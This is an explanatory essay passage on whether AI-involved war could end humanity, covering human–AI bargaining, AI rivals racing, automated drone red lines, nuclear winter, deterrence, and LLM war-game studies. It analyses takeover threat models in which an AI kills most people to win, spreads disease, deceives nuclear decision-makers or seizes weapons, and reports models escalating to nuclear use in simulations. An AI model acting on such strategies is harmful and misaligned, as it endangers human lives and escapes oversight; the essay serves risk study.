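| Keep the war limited | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wage total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the enemy holds back, holding back is worth 0.4q on average, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 0.1 + 0.2q. Holding back is better only if *q* is more than 0.5. Two sides that would both prefer a limited war will therefore fight a total one if each thinks the other probably will.

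How sure each side must be that the other will hold back depends on how much it would suffer in a total war. An AI with little to lose might get a payoff of 0.3 from mutual total war instead of 0.1, and it would then hold back only if it was more than 75 percent sure that people would. If mutual total war meant extinction, people would get nothing from it. On these numbers they should then hold back however little they trusted the AI, so the outcome would depend on the AI's decision.

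Goldstein's account of how enemies come to trust each other's restraint comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If several people each have to name a positive number, and win a prize only if they all name the same one, they tend to choose 1. It is the right answer only because everyone expects everyone else to notice it. Schelling thought limits in war worked the same way. A coastline is a good place to stop because both sides can see it, and a ban on all poison gas is easier to keep than a ban on using too much of it.

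Schelling also thought it mattered whether the enemy could retaliate in kind for a violation. History gives this some support. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which had none, in the 1930s, but Germany and Britain never used it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. In MacDonald's data, colonial powers, whose own cities were usually safe, targeted civilians much more often than states fighting each other did, though settlers' demand for land and racial contempt were probably part of the reason.

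AI systems might have nothing like the civilians and property that humans can lose in a war or agree to spare. If any AI system can be switched to military work, there may be no AI civilians. An AI might hold no territory and have no farms or homes. If its computers were in human cities, people could not attack them without killing their own civilians. The distinction between conventional and biological weapons would also matter little to AI systems, because they can't get ill.

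Goldstein probably overstates this. Data centres and power plants could serve as hostages much as cities do, because they are expensive, slow to replace and hard to hide, and an AI with long-term plans would have reason to protect them. He suggests something similar himself. Borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, he describes a published "price list" that matches each human city with a particular group of computers. He also proposes giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides could fight over a border and stop there.

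Data centres would make poor hostages because they would also run the AI's war effort. An army can leave a city alone and still win the war, but people could hardly defeat an AI without shutting down the computers it runs on. An AI could also keep copies of itself in many places, so losing one site would hurt it less than losing a city hurts a country. People also need the power plants that supply the data centres, so destroying them to punish an AI would cut off people's water pumps and refrigerators.

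A limit on this kind of war would probably have to protect some computers while allowing attacks on others, and both sides would need a way to check which were protected. Such a limit seems possible but much harder to arrange than an agreement to stop at a river. It would be easier to arrange before the war.

The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of war. States that fight each other with AI still have cities, civilians and borders, so they can still observe the old limits. Goldstein leaves out the case of an AI far stronger than humanity, which would not need to bargain over limits because people could do little to retaliate.

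Total war is still far from extinction. The Second World War came closer to total war than any other large modern conflict, and it killed about 3 percent of humanity. The Allies set out to destroy their enemies' ability to fight, and stopped bombing them once they surrendered. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people who could no longer resist, but because of its racial aims, not because the two sides had failed to agree on limits. A failure to agree on limits can explain why a war between humans and AI might kill billions, but extinction would require the killing to continue after humans could no longer resist.

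### Killing as a way of winning

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI, especially a weak one, to win. It might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out some of its threats to make the rest credible. Or it might be unable to make sure that people were harmless without killing them. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would not need to do this. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could devote far less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously troubled by humanity.

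According to Fearon, states have seldom used biological weapons partly because it is hard to protect their own people from infection. An AI would not have this problem unless it had human allies it wanted to keep. A disease could therefore be an attractive weapon for a weak AI, since it might disable a much larger enemy without requiring an army or destroying the power plants.

An AI in this position would have to be strong enough to run its own power supply and factories without people, but too weak to subdue people in any other way. That range may be narrow, and an AI that was growing quickly might pass through it in a few months or years. The period could still be dangerous, because an AI that feared a preventive attack would have reason to strike before it was able to win with less killing.

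Even in this case, the AI could stop attacking once organised resistance ended, without killing everyone. But a disease, unlike an army, would keep spreading after the AI had no further use for it.

### War between AI systems

Christiano worries so much about war between AI systems because a delay that hardly matters to an AI with no rivals can decide the outcome of a race.

Suppose two AI systems each control the same amount of industry, and both double it every 30 days. One of them pauses for three days so that people can move out of the way of its mines and reactors. When it resumes, its capacity relative to its rival's is

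2^(−3/30) ≈ 0.93

It is now about 7 percent behind and will stay that far behind as long as both grow at the same rate. A week's pause would put it 15 percent behind, and a 30-day pause would leave it with half as much as its rival. An unopposed victor that paused for the same three days would lose only about 1.5 parts in a trillion of what it could eventually have, by the earlier estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach.

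A 7 percent gap can matter a great deal in a fight. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. In his model, if two forces of equal quality fight to the end and one starts 7 percent smaller, the smaller force loses everything and the larger keeps 36 percent of its strength. In real battles, defenders have advantages and surprise matters a lot, but an AI that expected to fight an equal would still have good reason not to pause.

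People could then die without being anyone's target. Each side might seize land and power plants to keep them from the enemy, or attack power stations that also supplied cities. Each would also have reason to let its industry heat the planet, because it would gain all the extra capacity while its rival bore part of the damage. If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, this race would end soon, and the winner could safely slow down for the sake of any people who were left.

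In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that people would be safer with several rival AI systems than with one. An AI might stop a rival from exterminating humanity if it thought the rival would gain more from the extermination than it would. The systems might also be too busy with each other to attack people, who could use the time to recover some strength.

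Wu accepts that rival AI systems could still wipe people out, but assumes that none of them can destroy or control another. This assumption excludes the war that Christiano fears, in which each side could lose everything. Wu's argument is also about deliberate extermination. One AI might well block another's campaign to kill people, but neither would have the same reason to stop heating that both were causing. Rivals therefore seem to offer some protection against an AI that wants people dead, but much less against AI systems whose haste could kill people as a side effect.

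An AI that cared about people could even put them in danger, because its enemy could threaten them to make the AI give in. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a possible defence in which the AI visibly commits itself to act as if it also valued something harmless, and makes that thing slightly easier to threaten than the people. A rational enemy would then threaten the harmless thing instead.

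### Agreements between AI systems

If both AI systems paused for three days, neither would fall behind. They would need to trust each other, and AI systems might be better at this than states are. Clifton describes programs that can read each other's code. In the simplest example, a program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Neither side can then gain by submitting a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and refuse to cooperate.

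AI systems might also replace a war with a simulation of one. Suppose two sides want a territory worth 100, one has a 60 percent chance of winning it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War would then be worth 40 on average to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker. If a simulator they both trust picks the winner with the same odds, those averages rise to 60 and 40. The loser must still hand over the territory, so this works only if both sides can bind themselves in advance to accept the result.

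The same ability to make binding commitments could cause wars. Clifton compares the danger to two drivers heading towards each other, each trying to throw out the steering wheel first so that the other has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes AI systems that avoid rigid demands by making their commitments depend on what the other side has committed to. Even so, bargaining fails if one system is locked into demanding 50 percent of a resource and the other 70 percent, and they may then fight.

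The agreement also might not protect people. Only the two AI systems bargain in that model, and they could make a perfectly reliable deal to divide the Earth between them and leave nothing for anyone else. An agreement would help people by removing the pressure to hurry, but at least one side would still have to care enough about keeping them alive to ask for a pause.

### The story of automated red lines

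Critch and Tsimerman describe how a war between states could kill almost everyone even though no government wanted this. In their story, robots and cheap solar power make countries less dependent on trade, so each comes to see its neighbours as expendable. Armies replace soldiers with drones, partly because this seems to save lives. Commanders then let AI control fleets of tens of millions of drones, since people can't direct so many at once.

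Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program the fleets to attack automatically if anyone crosses a "red line". The programmed responses are too strong, so a small violation sets off a counterattack that crosses one of the other side's more serious red lines, and the attacks escalate. Leaders who try to stop this look weak at home. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the conflict spreads into a global war that kills almost all humans.

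The early steps are fairly believable. Hirsch (2025) reports that official policies still emphasise human control, but that the need for very fast responses is pushing armed forces towards more automation. Language models have also tended to escalate in war games. Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre describes a case in which human judgement mattered. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and did not report it to his superiors. If a red line had been programmed to trigger a response to any launch, the warning would have set it off.

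Whether the fighting escalates depends on how large each response is compared with the attack it answers. If each is 20 percent larger, the fiftieth is about 9,000 times as large as the first violation, whereas if each is 20 percent smaller, the fighting has almost stopped by then. Governments could therefore prevent much of the danger by programming each response to be slightly weaker than the attack, though they would have to resist the temptation to look tough.

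The weakest step is the last one, from a runaway drone war to the death of almost everyone. Responses can't keep growing once the weapons run out. For 50 million drones to kill 8 billion people, each would have to kill 160 on average. But these drones were built to guard borders and would spend much of the war destroying each other. They would also need factories and electricity that kept working while the societies around them collapsed. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why the war would reach countries that had no part in it, or why leaders would still worry about looking weak when most of their own people were dead.

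Maas, Matteucci and Cooke treat swarms of autonomous weapons as one possible route to global catastrophe and discuss what might prevent it. Their other main scenario is the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons. The red-lines story would be more convincing with nuclear weapons, because they can kill many people without targeting each one individually.

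## Whether nuclear war between AI-armed states could end humanity

A nuclear war could kill people in countries that took no part in it, because smoke from burning cities might cool the planet and ruin harvests everywhere. This effect, called nuclear winter, depends on fires, weather and farming, which AI would do little to change after the bombs had gone off. AI could matter more before a war, by affecting how many weapons states build and how likely they are to use them.

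### From warheads to famine

The fullest recent review of the science is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which a committee of scientists wrote at the request of the US Congress and published in June 2025. The National Academies divide the path from weapons to deaths into six stages:

- states choose how many weapons to fire, and at what
- heat and blast start fires, which produce soot
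- the heat of the fires carries the soot upwards
- soot high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight, so the land cools quickly, the oceans cool slowly and rainfall changes
- crops, forests and plankton grow less
- people run short of food, and societies cope or break down.

The effects on the climate depend heavily on how high the soot rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise higher.

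The committee proposed four wars for future studies to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist today, or for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee did no modelling and gave no death tolls. It also did not assess radioactive fallout, which its instructions excluded.

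The committee's main finding is that uncertainty compounds from one stage to the next. If four quantities in the chain could each be double or half the best guess, the final answer could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. The committee thinks the fires and people's reactions are the most uncertain. Researchers know little about how much burnable material a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much of the soot would rain out on its way up.

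The best-known disagreement is about how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan set off 100 small bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres and soon came down, so the world cooled only slightly. When they started with 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave about as much cooling as earlier studies had found, so the two sides agree fairly well about the effects of soot at that height. Critics replied that the simulation used a suburban area with little to burn and stopped before the fire had burned out.

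*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross, who sympathises with the civilian scientists, thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer. A threat to strike first is less believable if the smoke from even a successful strike would starve the attacker. This is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

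Better measurements would help more. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter for decades, notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings (abstract for CISAC's Stanford lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). No US agency has started the research that the committee recommended.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published the most widely cited estimate of the famine. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people the remaining food could support.

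| Soot high in the atmosphere | War | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the calories from the world's crops fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. The death tolls are based on the assumption that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many of its people as it can on a bare minimum diet and gives the rest nothing.

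These figures depend on the soot reaching the upper atmosphere, which Reisner doubts. The largest war also involves more than twice as many weapons as the National Academies' largest scenario. The estimate could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because it leaves out fallout, the breakdown of governments, and shortages of the fuel and fertiliser that farms need.

Newer modelling also includes damage to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the simulations used in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the largest war eventually destroys about 75 percent of the world's ozone. Soot blocks the ultraviolet light at first. As the soot clears, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35 between six and ten years after the war. The World Health Organization calls anything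 above 11 extreme. By the usual definition of the index, 35 would burn fair skin in about five to eight minutes and the darkest skin in 17 to 29. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes climate models in which a small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer more than a larger war further north.

People could protect themselves from the sun with clothing and by staying indoors at midday. Xu and colleagues estimate at most 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after the smaller war, and slightly fewer than normal after the larger one because of the years of shade. Both changes are tiny compared with the number of deaths from famine. Damage to crops and animals would matter much more to survivors, but nobody has estimated it yet.

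### Why even the severe estimates leave survivors

Xia's study used a world population of 6.7 billion, the figure for about 2010. Subtracting the 5.3 billion people without food and the roughly 360 million killed directly by the weapons leaves about a billion alive two years after the largest war.

Many of the countries likely to cope well with a nuclear winter are in the Southern Hemisphere. Australia and New Zealand do best because they are far from most targets, grow much more food than they eat, and are surrounded by ocean, which cools slowly. Argentina also does comparatively well. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study island refuges from global catastrophes, compared 38 island countries in 2023 and found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed their people even in a severe nuclear winter.

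About 34 million people live in those five countries, thousands of times more than the few thousand that might be enough for the species to recover, so humanity would survive even if the refuges did very badly. They might, because they import much of their fuel and machinery, and Australia's close military ties with the United States could make it a target.

Survivors elsewhere might find other sources of food. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* that people could grow mushrooms on dead trees, raise edible bacteria on natural gas and extract nutrients from leaves. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated that seaweed would still grow in tropical seas after the largest war. Within 9 to 14 months, seaweed farms could expand enough to supply calories equal to 45 percent of the world's food demand, with the seaweed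 divided among food, animal feed and fuel.

Nobody has ever expanded a food industry that fast, and a ruined world would struggle to supply the boats and ropes. But only a few such efforts would have to succeed to prevent extinction. One ten-thousandth of that seaweed would contain enough calories for 360,000 people, though they would need other foods too.

They would also not have to keep this up forever. Soot gradually falls out of the stratosphere, and most of the cooling would fade within about a decade. But the National Academies committee warns that the oceans could stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared, and that extra snow and ice might reflect enough sunlight to keep parts of the planet cold for much longer. It adds that the ocean predictions rely on a single model. A colder climate would reduce harvests for generations, but people survived the last ice age with stone tools.

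Toon is more pessimistic, writing in the CISAC abstract that deaths from environmental damage and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. He compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75 percent of known species. The two are physically similar, but a 2017 study that Toon co-wrote put the soot from the impact at about 15,000 million tonnes, a hundred times as much as in Xia's largest war. That soot left the Earth too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year. Some birds and mammals still survived, without the granaries, greenhouses and clothing that humans have.

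### Larger arsenals and weapons built for fallout

Future arsenals could be bigger. Xu and colleagues count about 9,600 deployable warheads in June 2025. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says China is on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and states with AI-run factories could probably build that many again.

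Ten times as many warheads would produce less than ten times the cooling, because attackers would run out of large cities and later bombs would fall on rubble or places with less to burn. Extra soot also matters less when the sky is already dark. If a layer of soot stops 90 percent of the sunlight, a second layer can only affect the remaining 10 percent. A bigger arsenal would be more dangerous if it led states to bomb countries they would otherwise have ignored, including those that could still grow food.

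Fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous at first but fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. People who stay in a good shelter for those two weeks avoid most of the danger.

In a radio discussion in 1950, Szilard described a hydrogen bomb meant to make sheltering for a few weeks nearly useless. The explosion would turn the bomb's cobalt jacket into cobalt-60, whose radioactivity halves only every 5.3 years. No country is publicly known to have built such a bomb.

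We can roughly estimate how large a cobalt bomb would have to be to kill everybody by assuming that the cobalt spreads evenly over the whole planet and that every neutron from the fusion explosion turns a cobalt atom into cobalt-60. Each megaton would then produce about 150 kilograms of cobalt-60.

| Cobalt-60 per square kilometre | Total needed | Initial radiation on open ground | Fusion explosions needed |
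|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 510 tonnes | 8.5 millisieverts a day | 3,400 megatons |
| 10 grams | 5,100 tonnes | 85 millisieverts a day | 34,000 megatons |

A dose of 4 to 5 sieverts received quickly kills about half of those who get no medical care. With one gram per square kilometre, someone living in the open would receive about 3 sieverts over the first year. That would cause many cancers, but the body copes much better with radiation spread over a year. With ten grams, the dose would reach 5 sieverts in about two months, and most people who stayed outdoors would probably die. The world's nuclear weapons have a combined yield of a few thousand megatons, so this would take roughly ten times today's total.

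Even then, some people could survive the cobalt-60 fallout. Thick walls cut the radiation by a factor of ten or more, survivors could scrape contaminated soil from around their homes, and only about 7 percent of the cobalt-60 would remain after 20 years. Winds would also spread it unevenly, leaving some places with far less. Killing everyone this way would therefore require a huge project deliberately designed to do so, which a very large machine-run industry might be able to carry out.

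In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine, a device that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. A state might want one as a deterrent because the threat would be terrifying and hard to doubt. Kahn rejected the idea because nobody could control the machine. If it went off by mistake, or if the enemy attacked anyway, it would kill the people it was supposed to protect.

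The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, that people often compare with Kahn's machine. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the country's leaders, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. Its weapons were ordinary missiles aimed at an enemy, and a person still made the final decision, so it was far from a machine for killing everybody. But it shows that a government may automate part of a nuclear launch if it fears losing the ability to retaliate.

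### How AI could weaken or strengthen nuclear deterrence

Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided nuclear war partly because of mutual assured destruction. If each side can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the other's cities, neither gains by striking first. This requires enough weapons to survive the first strike, so countries hide missiles on submarines and move others around on trucks.

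AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from satellites, drones and underwater microphones. But the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. If a country has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent

That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one submarine survives, with dozens of warheads on board. The attacker's real odds could be better, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same type. The defender can also use AI to plan routes and operate decoys.

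Missile defence has a similar problem. If a defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 200 incoming warheads, about ten get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 30,000. An attacker could combine the two methods by using its defences only against the few missiles that survived a first strike. This is the most worrying case, because each method would make up for the other's weaknesses.

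Fear of AI could cause much of the harm even if submarines stayed hidden, because a government might respond to this danger long before the attack could work. If it feared losing its missiles, it might build more of them. It might also plan to fire them as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

But such a war might produce less smoke than a traditional one. An attacker trying to disarm its enemy would aim at missile silos, ports and bases, many of which are far from large cities. Better detection could therefore make nuclear war more likely but a nuclear winter less severe, though the victim would probably fire its remaining weapons at cities.

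AI can also weaken deterrence by affecting the people who make decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could do this by making human blind spots worse, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. Even without the power to launch anything, an AI adviser that produced a confident attack plan within seconds could make waiting look irresponsible.

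Governments have shown some caution about letting AI make the launch decision. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. They add that nuclear uses of AI are clearly not a priority for the Pentagon currently, although it has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent military operations. Even if people keep control of the final decision, AI could still influence everything that leads up to it.

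The same technology could make deterrence more stable. AI could protect command networks from hackers, an area where Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is making progress. It could also help recognise false alarms. A leader who trusts the warning system and expects the country's submarines to survive an attack can wait before deciding whether to launch.

Automatic retaliation is a more doubtful way to get this stability. It would assure an enemy that killing the leaders could not prevent a response, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that aggressors could use it too. In their experiment, members of the British parliament and the public considered a hypothetical scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to help. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

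If the survey's findings would hold in a real crisis, governments have a reason to automate even when they know it is dangerous. Two rivals that both did so would be taking much the same gamble as a state that built Kahn's doomsday machine, but with millions or billions of lives at stake rather than everyone's. The incentive seems real, although a survey can't show how leaders would behave with missiles pointed at them.

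### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed, because it could threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. Governments would therefore disable such projects, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to build superintelligence.

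They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it with mutual assured destruction. They think a national crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that in the worst foreseeable outcome everyone dies.

Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because sabotage has to succeed before the AI project does, whereas the threat of nuclear retaliation can work even if the victim cannot stop the attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore says that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. It mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. Those attacks delayed the programme without ending it, and a delay might not be enough against an AI project close to success.

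The calculation for submarines also applies to data centres. If spies have an 80 percent chance of finding a data centre and saboteurs then have a 70 percent chance of disabling it, they have a 56 percent chance of stopping each site. If the government has five sites and any one of them could complete the project, the chance of stopping them all is about 6 percent. Hidden and scattered computers would undermine deterrence by sabotage for the same reason that hidden submarines support nuclear deterrence. Today's largest data centres would be hard to hide because they are enormous and use as much power as a city, but better algorithms could allow smaller ones to do the same work.

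*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to hacking and secret sabotage that states could deter each other only by threatening missile attacks. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. States would also argue about what justified a strike, since no clear line separates ordinary AI research from a bid for superintelligence.

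The proposal might increase the danger of nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, in order to reduce the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, which might leave none. Whether this reduces the risk of extinction overall depends on how likely the superintelligence would be to kill everyone and how reliably sabotage would stop it. If both sides could reach an agreement that each could check, it would achieve the same thing with less risk.

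### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems handle nuclear crises by having language models play the leaders in simulations. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and four colleagues, tested five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

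In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival superpowers, and nuclear weapons were used in almost every game. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose from 30 actions, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what they had announced. Occasionally, an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

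At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a player at least threatened an attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which an accident escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

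GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, but in every game with one. A test without time pressure could have made it look safe. After a nuclear move of any kind, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Other experiments have produced much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed countries into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so it isn't clear which difference explains the lower escalation.

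A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues count single decisions and Payne counts whole games. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each had only a 1 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

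1 − 0.99^31 ≈ 27 percent

This explains only part of the gap. Payne's players also had to win, and each strike made another more likely. In a real crisis that lasted for weeks, a small chance of disaster in each decision could likewise add up.

Models' answers also change for reasons that should not matter. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose nuclear threats or strikes in about 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, although some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same game position in different languages, and some recommended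 a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

An adviser this inconsistent would be a poor guide in a crisis. The war games are good at exposing such faults but much worse at predicting what governments would do. The models faced no real losses, some had instructions to win, and none of these studies tested a human leader using an AI adviser. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games should not inform military planning unless their users can show, in a form others can check, that this is safe, partly because a language model may both choose the moves and decide their results. All the models tested are also older than today's best. The games end when the missiles are launched, so they can show how a nuclear war might start but not how many people would survive it.

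### Mass death and extinction

A large nuclear exchange between AI-armed states, aimed at cities, would kill hundreds of millions of people even if Reisner is right about the soot. If the civilian scientists are right, famine could kill several billion more, most of them in countries that took no part in the war. AI could make such a war more likely by threatening submarines, shortening the time for decisions or giving states a reason to attack each other's data centres. It could also make war less likely by catching false alarms. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be larger.

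Extinction is far less likely. For everyone to starve, Xia's worst-case projection would have to be wrong about the places where it shows food remaining, and fishing, greenhouses, stored grain and emergency foods would have to fail there too. Cobalt bombs could make these places much more dangerous, but states would need to build them on a scale that serves no ordinary war aim. A 2025 RAND study also concluded that existing nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone.

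Nuclear war could still contribute to extinction by leaving humanity too weak to survive a later threat. A few million people on southern islands could recover from a decade of bad harvests if left alone, but they would have little defence against an engineered disease, or against a surviving AI that tried to take their land or stop them from building something that might threaten it.

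## Whether every last survivor could be reached

A war that killed 99 percent of humanity would still leave 80 million people, and an AI trying to kill everyone would have to find them all. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, is one of the few detailed studies of whether an AI could do so. RAND is an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

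Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team expected to find people too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out, and then tried to prove itself wrong. It worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly describe as threats to the species. An attempt succeeded only if it killed everyone. The researchers did not ask whether an AI would want to kill people, and they were sceptical of forecasts that put a percentage on the risk.

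### RAND's three scenarios

RAND considered three ways AI could cause a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not hit everyone and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

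Disease worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave hundreds of thousands alive, but Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The team was more cautious in the full report, writing in a passage quoted by The Sociable that it could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

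The main obstacle to reaching every survivor is that some communities would cut themselves off. This worked in 1918, when the governor of American Samoa quarantined the islands against influenza and nobody there died of it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship land, the disease killed about a fifth of the population. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the coronavirus reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020.

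Deliberate heating of the planet was the scenario that came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer does not think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but describes AI's part in it as unclear.

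Heating the planet with greenhouse gases would reach people whom a disease could not. The gases would spread through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a remote island would be no safer than a city. They would also last too long for anyone to wait them out. But the oceans would delay the warming, and people with a reliable power supply could hold out in cooled shelters, so an attacker might still have to cut off their power.

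While people were in charge, it would be hard to prepare such an attack in secret. In 2018 scientists inferred from air samples that someone was again making a banned ozone-destroying gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions had risen by only about 13,000 tonnes a year. RAND's scenario involves more than 10,000 times that amount, and even an AI that stored the gas before releasing any would need factories on the scale of a major world industry.

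Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable while people still run the world, because someone would probably notice the warming and shut down the factories. But the claim doesn't cover an AI that had won the war and whose industry overheated the Earth as a side effect, with nobody left who could stop it.

### Four things an AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI could not cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

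- the aim of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems needed to do it, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not find out in time
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

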